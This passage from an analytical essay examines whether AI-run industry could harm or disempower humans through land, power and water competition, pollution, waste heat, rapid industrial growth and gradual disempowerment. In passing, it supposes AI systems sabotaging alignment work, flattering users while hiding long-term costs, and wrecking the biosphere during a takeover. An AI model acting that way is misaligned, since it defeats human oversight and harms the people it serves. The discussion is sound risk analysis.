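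Solar developers could more plausibly outbid farmers for land. A hectare of wheat at the world's average yield produces about 3.5 tonnes of grain a year, worth roughly $700. In a 2022 study of American solar farms, Mark Bolinger and Greta Bolinger found that a typical one with sun-tracking panels generates about 970 megawatt-hours per hectare a year. At $40 a megawatt-hour, that is worth about $39,000. Panels cost far more than seed, so the difference in profit is much smaller, but American solar developers often offer landowners several times the rent a farmer would pay.

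Even so, the US Department of Agriculture found that wind and solar farms in rural areas took up an area equal to less than 0.05 per cent of the country's farmland in 2020. They don't take up more partly because customers need only so much electricity. This scenario therefore requires machines to use vastly more electricity than they do today.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent. The IEA puts data centres' share of world electricity demand in 2025 at 1.5 per cent. Dividing 485 TWh by the 28,600 TWh of world consumption in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives 1.7 per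 cent. The two figures probably differ because the IEA's totals do not all count the same things.

The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. They would account for roughly 9 per cent of the growth in world demand that Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports for the five years to 2030. The highest of the IEA's 2025 forecasts, covered in PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*, puts data centres at about 4.4 per cent of world electricity in 2035. If these forecasts are right, homes, factories and vehicles will still use nearly all of the world's electricity for at least the next decade.

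Projections of AI's energy use could be wrong because two large trends have opposite effects on it. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question, and people are using AI for more of these energy-intensive tasks. Shortages of chips, gas turbines and grid connections make very fast growth less likely before 2030, though companies are investing heavily to relieve them.

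The rush to build also creates some of the waste seen in the contest model. American developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas power plants, and about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses, because it has no grid to fall back on. The extra turbines let the owner start running sooner, but turbines can be hard to find, and other buyers may have to wait for theirs.

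### Who pays near the data centres

Local effects can be much larger than the global share suggests. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024. In the United States, the IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand up to 2030. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could together need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Many of these projects will probably never go ahead.

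The clearest evidence about household bills comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest electricity market in the United States and serves about 66 million people. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and customers cover the cost. The market's independent monitor estimated that data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The data centres' share is roughly $450 for each resident, although businesses pay part of it.

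These auctions are only one part of the cost of power. PJM's total wholesale costs rose by 46 per cent, or about $18 billion, to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 covered by Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026). Data centres accounted for 9 per cent of that total, or about $5.1 billion. So even if all of their costs were new, most of the increase had other causes.

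Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put more of the blame on PJM itself. They say that power bills in the region have risen by about 20 per cent, mainly because of the way PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand, and they estimate that errors in its model will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centres, which is a reason for some caution. The two explanations are compatible, however, because a badly designed auction can turn a modest increase in demand into a large increase in price.

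Expected demand can also raise prices before it appears. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had removed data centres from its forecast. They warned that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

High prices should encourage companies to build more power plants, but so far companies have not built enough. In July 2026 the price in PJM's capacity auction reached its legal maximum and the shortfall in reserves grew. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes an analyst who said the system fails to "bring online new capacity". PJM thinks demand from data centres could grow by another 70 GW by 2038, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland,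 2026).

Data centres do not always make power more expensive. The IEA points out that a large and steady customer can lower the average price in a region with spare power plants by sharing the fixed costs. Governments can also make data centres pay for the new plants and power lines they need. PJM's customers are paying more partly because demand has grown faster than supply, which resembles the first stage of being priced out. But nearly all of them can still afford electricity, and they can complain to regulators who can change the rules.

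### Water

In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that the world's data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including water used to cool their machines, generate their electricity and make their chips. That is equal to about 0.014 per cent of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres people take each year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, about 70 per cent of which goes to farming.

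Estimates of water use vary widely because companies publish little about it. Alex de Vries-Gao (*Patterns*, 2025) estimated that AI alone had a water footprint of 312 to 765 billion litres in 2025. Tianqi Xiao and colleagues (*Nature Sustainability*, 2025) estimated that AI servers in the United States could have a yearly water footprint of 731 to 1,125 billion litres between 2024 and 2030. Even the highest of these figures is only about 0.25% of the water Americans withdraw each year.

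Water is expensive to move, however, so a town depends on its own river or aquifer. In a 2021 study, Md Abu Bakar Siddik, Arman Shehabi and Landon Marston found that about a fifth of the water American data centres used directly came from areas where water was already moderately or highly scarce. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents learned this only after the city gave up a legal fight to keep the figure from a newspaper.

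Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the environmental harm from AI falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while a few well-resourced actors get most of the benefits. Poor communities are also less able to sue, move away or pay for another source of water. But data centres could cause a water shortage in a dry district without endangering humanity as a whole.

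### Land

Data centres themselves take up little land. One of the largest, which Meta is building in Louisiana, occupies about 9 square kilometres of former farmland and should eventually use at least 2 GW. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. If they all used as much power per square kilometre as the Louisiana site, they would cover about 500 square kilometres.

Generating their electricity could take much more land. At the output per unit of area that Bolinger and Bolinger measured, generating 950 TWh a year would take about 9,800 square kilometres of solar farms, slightly less than the area of Lebanon. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, so the panels would cover 0.06 per cent of it even if developers built them all on fields. Developers can also use deserts, roofs and pasture, and much of the electricity will come from gas, wind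 and nuclear power.

By the same figures, the world is far from Critch and Tsimerman's story. Solar panels on all the world's cropland would generate about 1.6 million TWh a year, more than fifty times the electricity the world uses now. If data centres' use kept growing by 17 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 51 years. If it doubled every year, as it might with robots that built more robots, it would take about 12 years. For farming to disappear soon after 2030, as it does in the story, growth would have to be far faster than the industry has ever achieved. Using that much energy would also release a lot of waste heat.

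### Biofuels and the price of food

People can go hungry without losing all their farmland, as the history of biofuels suggests. In 2005 the United States began to require fuel companies to blend ethanol, which American distillers make mostly from maize, into petrol, and in 2007 Congress greatly increased the requirement. The share of the country's maize that went into ethanol rose from about 14 per cent in 2005 to about 40 per cent in 2010. Politicians wanted to help farmers and import less oil, and drivers wanted to fill their tanks, without anyone intending to take food from the poor.

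Food prices rose sharply worldwide in 2007 and 2008. Tens of thousands of people marched in Mexico City over the price of tortillas, and there were riots in several other countries. Estimates at the time differed widely on how much biofuels had contributed. Donald Mitchell, an economist at the World Bank, attributed 70 to 75 per cent of the rise in food commodity prices since 2002 to biofuels and their consequences, including low grain stocks, speculation and export bans. American officials put the contribution of biofuels at 2 or 3 per cent. Expensive oil, bad harvests and a weak dollar had also raised prices, and it was hard to separate the causes.

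Later studies found a substantial effect. In the *American Economic Review* in 2013, Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker calculated what happens when ethanol takes 5 per cent of the calories in the world's maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. The rise in price is approximately

share of supply taken / (response of supply + response of demand)

When food prices rise by 10 per cent, farmers produce only about 1 per cent more and people consume about half a per cent less. Together these make up for a loss of about 1.5 per cent of supply, so taking 5 per cent of supply raises prices by roughly a third. Roberts and Schlenker estimated the rise at about 30 per cent, or 20 per cent after allowing for the part of the grain that returns from distilleries as animal feed.

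A buyer can therefore cause hardship without taking much of the total supply. Families who spent a tenth of their income on food barely noticed the higher prices, while families who spent half of it had to eat less or give up other things. The law also required fuel companies to buy ethanol even when maize was expensive, so they behaved like buyers with almost unlimited money. AI buyers with enough money could raise the price of land in a similar way.

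Ethanol did not cause a worldwide famine, partly because farmers planted more maize. Food prices fell again after 2012. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the ethanol requirement had added about 21,000 square kilometres to American cropland by 2016. The new cropland helped people who bought food but destroyed grassland where birds and other wildlife had lived. The law limited how much maize ethanol could count towards the requirement, and people who were unhappy with the law could vote. AI systems that kept expanding might have no such limit, and in the threat model voters have lost the power to impose one.

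Ethanol also gives a rough idea of when solar farms for machines might start to seriously affect food prices. Solar farms covering 5 per cent of the world's cropland would generate about 78,000 TWh a year, nearly three times the world's current electricity use. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would reach that level in about 32 years. Farmers would have decades to raise yields and developers could put panels elsewhere, so a slow expansion would probably do much less harm than a sudden one.

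## Heat, pollution and other changes to the environment

AI-run industry could harm even people who kept their full share of the world's resources, because industry also changes the air, soil and climate around it. A family could keep its farm and its water rights but lose the use of both if industry poisoned the river and summers became too hot for wheat.

### Emissions and pollution today

So far AI causes only a small part of the world's pollution. The IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres to double by 2035, from about 175 million tonnes a year to about 350 million, roughly 2 per cent of all emissions from electricity generation. The current figure is about 0.5 per cent of the 35.8 billion tonnes that the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports for the whole energy sector in 2025.

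Some AI companies' emissions are rising quickly. Schön and colleagues report that Google's were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, although the company had become more efficient and bought more renewable power. Microsoft reported in 2023 that its emissions had risen by 29 per cent since 2020. Schön and colleagues caution that corporate secrecy makes the total harm hard to measure.

The race for electricity has also brought air pollution closer to people's homes. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began running gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, because the grid could not supply enough power in time. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines in 2025, none with an air permit. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 US tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The county later issued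 a permit for 15 turbines. The IEA thinks data centres may have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Yuelin Han and colleagues estimated in 2024 that air pollution linked to American data centres could cause about 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030. Buxton (2026), in *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center*, identifies noise as another local harm, since long exposure disturbs sleep and raises the risk of heart disease. Discarded hardware also pollutes. Peng Wang and colleagues calculated in 2024 that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste in total by 2030. By comparison, the world threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone.

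Data centres may also warm the areas around them. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) used satellite measurements to compare temperatures before and after AI data centres opened, and found that the land surface warmed by about 2°C on average. More than 340 million people could be affected. But OneStop ESG points out that the satellites measured ground temperature, not the air temperature people feel. Replacing a field with roofs and asphalt would also warm the ground, even without any heat from the computers.

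### What machines tolerate and people don't

Leaded petrol is a good precedent for pollution that helps machines run and harms people. In the 1920s oil and car companies began adding lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and the exhaust damaged children's brains all over the world. American regulators began to require unleaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

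Humans and machines tolerate quite different conditions:

| Condition | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | In very humid air, healthy young adults begin to overheat at about 31°C | Industrial-grade chips typically work from −40 to 85°C |
| Humidity | Dangerous in hot weather, because sweat can't evaporate | Damp speeds up corrosion, and very dry air lets static build up |
| Oxygen | People soon lose consciousness if it falls below about 10 per cent of the air | Unnecessary for chips, and corrodes metal |
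| Lead and mercury | Poisonous even in small amounts | Mostly harmless |
| Hydrogen sulphide | Workplace limit of about 10 parts per million | Can corrode circuits at a few parts per billion |

Machines can benefit from air that would suffocate people. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed data centre filled with dry nitrogen off the coast of Scotland. After two years, 6 of its 855 servers had failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a similar group on land. Microsoft thought the likely reasons included the lack of oxygen and the absence of people bumping into the equipment.

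But machines are more sensitive than people in some ways. Some gases damage circuits at concentrations thousands of times lower than the limit for workers, and chip factories need much cleaner air than people do. Today's AI hardware also needs powerful cooling. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), air cooling alone is not enough once a rack of servers uses more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, which is now common. Machine owners would therefore have reasons to limit some kinds of pollution. However, they could meet most of these needs by filtering and cooling the air inside their buildings, which would not protect people outside.

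Pollution would have to be extreme to kill everyone. Dirty air already kills millions of people a year, yet the world's population is still growing. In Critch's scenario, the production web eventually uses up the oxygen in the air. Ordinary burning could not do this, because burning all known reserves of fossil fuel would use less than half of one per cent of the atmosphere's oxygen, which totals about 1.2 million billion tonnes. A persistent poison in water or soil is a more plausible danger, especially if it builds up for decades before anyone notices. Heat is a more predictable danger, because almost all the energy industry uses ends up as heat.

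### The arithmetic of waste heat

The world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, the Energy Institute reports. An exajoule is 10^18 joules, and a year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the average power is

600 × 10^18 / (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 19 × 10^12 watts

or 19 trillion watts. The Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so humanity releases about 0.037 watts of heat per square metre. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam likewise use a figure of about 0.04.

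Waste heat causes a very small part of global warming. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in the UN climate panel's 2021 report, estimates that all human influences together added 2.72 watts per square metre between 1750 and 2019. That is more than 70 times as much as waste heat adds. Greenhouse gases have a larger effect because the carbon dioxide from burning coal traps heat for centuries, while the heat from the burning itself escapes to space fairly soon.

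If energy use grew a hundredfold, its waste heat would add about 3.7 watts per square metre, close to the 3.93 that Forster and colleagues give for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Their best estimate is that such a doubling would eventually warm the Earth by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Energy use would grow more than a hundredfold if it doubled seven times.

The following table assumes that waste heat warms the climate as much per watt as carbon dioxide does:

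| Energy use compared with 2025 | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming | Years if use doubles every year | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.3°C | 3.3 | 78 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 3°C | 6.6 | 156 |
| 400 times | 15 | 11°C | 8.6 | 203 |
| 1,000 times | 37 | 28°C | 10 | 234 |

Energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would take about 270 years. The warming would also lag behind the growth, because the oceans heat up slowly. But the higher figures may be too low, because Forster and colleagues expect each extra watt to cause more warming as the Earth gets hotter.

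Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that, after about 7°C of warming, some regions would have spells too hot and humid for even a resting person to survive outdoors. At 11 or 12°C, these regions would include most of the places where people now live. In the table, warming goes from 3°C to 11°C after only two more doublings of energy use. If energy use doubled every year, people would have little time between the first serious warming and conditions that killed them.

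Fossil fuels would cause a crisis much sooner than waste heat would. If the energy sector burned them at a hundred times the current rate, it would release more carbon dioxide in one year than humans have released since 1850. Waste heat is therefore mainly a problem for an industry that has replaced fossil fuels with nuclear fission or fusion.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that industrial expansion might kill people by boiling the oceans. Boiling away all the world's seawater would take about 3.7 × 10^27 joules. Doing so in ten years would require more than 600,000 times the power humanity uses now, even if no heat escaped to space. People outdoors would die long before the oceans boiled away. Greenblatt adds that AI systems that cared slightly about humans might wreck the biosphere but keep people alive in shelters, which would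 delay the systems' expansion less than keeping the Earth's surface livable.

### How fast automated industry could grow

In a calculation described by UC San Diego, the physicist Tom Murphy extended the historical growth of energy use, about tenfold a century. After 400 years, humanity would use more power than the Earth receives from the Sun. Murphy argues that past growth therefore can't continue. But at that rate, even a hundredfold rise would take two centuries, which leaves plenty of time to change course. The danger from AI depends on whether machines' energy use could grow much faster.

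*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that AI could stop the number of human workers from limiting industrial growth. Today, a new factory is useless without people to staff it. If AI could do all human mental work and control robots, factories could produce their own workforce. Output would then double in the time the machines took to replace their worn-out parts and build a complete second set of themselves.

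Binder estimates this doubling time from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. If machines reinvested everything they produced, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If they reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years. Binder assumes no new technology, which could make growth faster.

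Growth would start more slowly because few robots exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. If total energy use followed the same path and then doubled every one to two years, it would reach a hundred times its current level about 11 to 15 years after the boom began. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), growth reaches a thermodynamic limit about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence.

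Current industry is far from that pace. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Shortages of reducers, the precision parts that gear down a robot's motors, limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, whereas Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of the start. The shortages that hold back data-centre construction can also last for years, according to slides in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. That estimate assumes AI boosts productivity in an economy still run by people, so it does not test Binder's scenario.

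Binder answers several objections. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would slow growth very little. Cheap oil would run out, but electricity could replace it. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. Still, doubling every year is close to the fastest growth that existing technology allows, because it requires every industry to expand together and nearly all output to go into more machines. Permits, accidents, bad investments and lack of demand would slow it. But even if doubling took three years, as it does for today's robots, a hundredfold rise would take only twenty years.

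Competition is the main reason to think anyone would reinvest so much. Binder expects countries and companies to put most of their output into growth to keep up with each other, since a two-year lead would mean four times the production, including of weapons. If one state banned robots, its neighbors would still build the factories. Warming would be a weak deterrent, because each company or state would bear only part of the damage it caused.

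Greater efficiency could delay environmental harm. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that AI could cut more waste from transport, bureaucracy and war than it adds through computing, and that halting its growth would be a mistake. They also warn that a fully automated economy might use the savings to expand. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat before it does anything useful. Even if AI eliminated all of that loss, energy use would return to its original level before output had doubled twice.

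### Solar power and industry in space

Solar and wind power add less heat than nuclear power because they use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Zhu and Zhu call them thermodynamically safe for this reason. That is nearly right, but solar panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb some sunlight that the ground would have reflected. The extra heat for each unit of electricity is

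(share of sunlight the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) / efficiency of the panel

Suppose a solar panel reflects 10 per cent of sunlight and turns 20 per cent into electricity. On cropland that reflects 20 per cent, it adds half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity. On pale desert that reflects 35 per cent, it adds 1.25 units. A fission plant would add about three units, because it turns only around a third of its heat into electricity, and that electricity also becomes heat when someone uses it. A fusion plant that drove similar steam turbines would add about the same amount.

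Solar power can't solve the problem at a very large scale, however, because it needs too much land. Generating 2,000 trillion watts, about a hundred times humanity's current energy use, would take 180 million square kilometres at the output Bolinger and Bolinger measured on American solar farms, and the Earth has only 149 million square kilometres of land. An industry of that size would have to put panels on the sea, leave the Earth, or use nuclear power, which would heat the planet.

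In space, industry could release its heat without warming the Earth. Cooling is harder there because machines can only radiate heat, with no air or water to carry it away. A data centre using a billion watts would need more than a square kilometre of radiators at room temperature. Zhu and Zhu point out that the rocket launch also heats the Earth. This heating seems modest. If a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of equipment that uses 50 watts per kilogram, the equipment keeps more heat off the Earth in about four months than the fuel released, not counting the energy needed to build the rocket and equipment.

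Moving industry into space would not reduce warming if the power were beamed back to Earth. Balbi and Lingam note that such energy warms the planet like energy produced on it. Space is best suited to computing, which can send its results to Earth by radio, and to factories whose products stay in space. Some companies might move for the constant sunlight, but if moving cost more than staying, they would lose ground to rivals that stayed and heated the Earth.

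### Would machines inevitably reshape the Earth?

Waste heat and pollution are by-products of growth. Forrest Landry, an independent researcher, has made a stronger claim, that machines able to maintain themselves would inevitably change the environment to suit their own parts. Supporters call this "substrate-needs convergence". It differs from the better-known idea of instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks power and resources because they help with almost any goal. In Landry's argument, no AI has to plan anything:

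1. Machines that no longer needed people would have to replace their own worn-out parts, so they would run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make them.
2. Parts and software would vary. Those whose effects on their surroundings led to more copies of themselves would become more common.
3. Hardware and human bodies need different conditions.
4. No control system could detect every one of these effects. If it removed the harmful variants it could detect, the others would spread.
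5. The environment would therefore drift towards what machines need, until humans could no longer survive.

Landry estimates that this would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Nobody can check this estimate against experience because no such machinery exists.

The second step is much less certain than it sounds, because selection favours a part only if it does better than its rivals. Air without oxygen would slow corrosion in every machine, so a variant that used its own energy to remove the oxygen would gain no advantage over those that did nothing. Selection can favour local changes, because a factory that drains a marsh gets a dry site for itself. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen as a waste product, and they did not need the oxygen to outcompete anyone. Global damage from machines is likewise more plausible as waste than as an adaptation.

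The needs of humans and machines also conflict less than the argument assumes. Most computers work well in rooms where people are comfortable, and hardware that tolerates a wide range of conditions can run without anyone changing them. The usual reason to damage the environment would be to save money, for instance by skipping a filter, and a fine or a rule can remove that incentive.

The argument is also weak on variation. Factories make parts to a fixed design, and software can check whether a copy is exact. Landry's supporters expect standard parts to speed up machine evolution because the same code runs everywhere, but standard parts also vary less, which gives selection fewer differences to act on. Systems that learn from experience support the argument better because they change in ways nobody has specified.

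Finally, people can survive without controlling every effect of industry, as long as they keep temperature, air, water, food and exposure to poisons within certain limits, most of which they can measure. The difficulty is with harms that nobody has thought to measure. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The harm went unnoticed for more than forty years, as one would expect from Landry's argument, but it could still be corrected because governments could make the manufacturers stop.

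## What happens when AI systems no longer need humans

Governments could make companies stop producing CFCs because those companies needed customers, workers and permission to operate. Governments had to take some notice of their citizens because they also depended on them. If AI systems ran industry and no longer needed people, this kind of pressure might stop working.

### How people stop harmful industry now

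Workers can refuse to take part in harmful projects. In 1971 a developer planned to build luxury houses on Kelly's Bush, a patch of natural woodland beside Sydney Harbour. Local residents asked the builders' union for help, and its members refused to work there. When the developer threatened to hire non-union labour, workers on one of its office buildings warned that they would leave it half finished forever. The bush is still there, but a developer with robot builders could have ignored the union.

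Customers can refuse to buy products made in harmful ways. Tuna boats in the eastern Pacific used to set their nets around dolphins, because tuna swim beneath them, and many of the dolphins drowned. American shoppers boycotted the tuna, and in 1990 the largest canning companies stopped buying fish caught this way. Dolphin deaths fell from nearly 100,000 in 1989 to under 4,000 in 1993, although an agreement between the fishing nations also helped.

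Even a government funded by oil needs some of its people. In 1978 striking oil workers in Iran cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which deprived the shah's government of much of its income. The army declared itself neutral in February 1979, and the government fell.

The dolphins had no leverage of their own, and they survived because people with leverage took their side. If nobody needed humans, humans would have to hope for similar help.

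### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their leverage without any AI seizing power. Companies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and shopping, and partly because they need people to function. If machines do the work, that need disappears, and people's ability to steer them weakens.

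Most people get their income and much of their influence from work. The International Labour Organization estimates that about 52 per cent of the world's income goes to labour. Earlier machines took over some tasks and created others for people to do, but AI that could do any mental work could take over the new tasks too. Companies would replace their staff to keep up with competitors, then let AI decide what to produce and where to invest. As wages shrank, people would buy less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks even if they are richer than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

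Ideas that harm the people who hold them have tended to die out. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave the 80,000 Hours podcast the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. But AI systems can produce and spread ideas without eating or raising children, so an idea could catch on among them even if it was disastrous for humans. Duvenaud's example is the idea that it is irresponsible to spend resources on a human when the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that are more admirable.

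A state that taxes AI companies and fights with autonomous weapons doesn't need to tax its citizens' wages or have them serve in the military. It also has no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said. Democracies might be at a disadvantage, because jobless citizens who lived on government payments would have a strong incentive to campaign full time for larger ones. Governments might then limit their citizens' influence to keep politics stable.

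These changes could reinforce each other. A company that no longer employs anyone can still pay lobbyists to oppose a tax on its profits, and AI-made media can persuade voters that the tax would be unfair.

In the last step of the paper's argument, humans' loss of influence could lead to their extinction. The economy and the state keep growing, but what they produce has less and less to do with human needs. People have too little money to outbid machines for resources and too little political power to change the rules, so they may eventually be unable to get what they need to live. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI, and thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long.

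This last step of the argument is the least developed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, calls for concrete examples of activities that would harm humans, such as heavy emissions or an end to farming, and an estimate of how strong the incentives for them would be. Solar farms on cropland and waste heat are possible examples, but both would require machines to use vastly more energy than they do now. Humans who had lost influence would have one less defence against that growth, but their loss of influence would not cause it.

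There is little sign so far that humans are losing influence. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles, and presents a wider loss of influence as a possibility that has not been measured. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that fewer than one in a thousand conversations with an AI assistant might seriously distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. It also warns that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win on efficiency even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing some of it.

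### What oil states suggest

When a country lives on oil or other natural resources, its government doesn't depend on citizens' taxes and can lose its reason to look after its people. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, warns that the same could happen to governments funded by AI. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

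In the oil states of Saudi Arabia and Oman, most citizens are far from poor and get free health care and education, but they have little say in how their rulers govern. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Oil states are therefore better evidence that people may lose political power, or never gain it, than that they will starve. But the rulers of these states are human and still need soldiers, officials and oil workers, so these states don't show what a government would do if it needed nobody.

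### Could owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own things after they lost their jobs. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Aligned AI could also invest people's money and explain what politicians were doing. The likely result would be a dangerous concentration of power in a few human hands rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

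A rough calculation shows how much the incomes of poorer people would depend on taxes. According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the poorer half of the world's population receives about 8 per cent of all income and owns about 2 per cent of all wealth. If all income came from wealth and was distributed in the same way, this half would receive only 2 per cent, and the economy would have to grow fourfold for their income to return to its current level. But if governments took half of all income in tax and shared it equally, the poorer half would receive 26 per cent. The revenue would have to be shared across borders, but a worker in Bangladesh has no vote in the countries where most AI companies are based.

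The essay also presents Carl Shulman's argument that a few leaders with honest AI advisers could agree to stop a ruinous race. It adds that cooperation would be easier because these leaders would deal with each other repeatedly. Its guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Another objection is that the threat depends on a level of alignment that may not last. The threat is most distinctive if AI systems don't seize power but also don't serve people well enough to warn them. People would set millions of capable systems to work on improving alignment. If the systems did the work honestly, alignment would improve, and if they sabotaged it, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. But the essay describes one way this middle state could persist, in which customers prefer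 AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term costs, and those who insist on the truth are a shrinking minority.

Duvenaud agrees that aligned AI is the best reason for hope but sees two weaknesses in that hope. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before the First World War. Governments may also not let citizens use AI that is fully loyal to its user, since it could help organise a very effective protest. Governments would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else would have a restricted version.

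These replies apply more strongly to ordinary people than to leaders. But whether a few leaders keep their power matters less when the threat is that competition harms people as a side effect. If fifty people control the machines, humanity as a whole isn't disempowered, but the other eight billion depend on those fifty much as the dolphins depended on shoppers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for another reason. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, so society in these scenarios slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who expect a sound bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs may organise while employers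 still need them. Jedlička therefore expects the approach of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

This makes a quiet, unopposed decline less likely, though people don't always act in time or on the same side. They could also keep their elections and legislatures while having little effect on events. Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal authority could outlast effective influence, which would make the loss of influence harder to recognise.

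### The Noema essay

In a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards and colleagues argued that before AI could do without people, machines would have to take over everything from mining to laying internet cables, and people could stop at each major step. They also argued that until then, a superintelligent AI would presumably recognise that it needed humans as much as humans need the plants that make oxygen, so mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, was much more likely than competition.

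The essay held that none of the usual causes of extinction applied to AI. That is less clearly true in 2026:

- **Competition for resources.** People still supply AI systems with everything they use. But data centres now bid against households for electricity, so some people already bear costs because other people want AI.
- **Hunting.** Richards and colleagues wrote that AI could not physically hunt people, and treated autonomous weapons as another checkpoint. Russia and Ukraine have since used drones that can steer themselves to a target after a person has chosen it.
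- **Changes to the environment.** AI's emissions are still small. The essay took some comfort from the fact that developers need to pre-train a model only once, but companies have kept training new ones, and running AI agents takes a lot of energy.

### How much work still needs people

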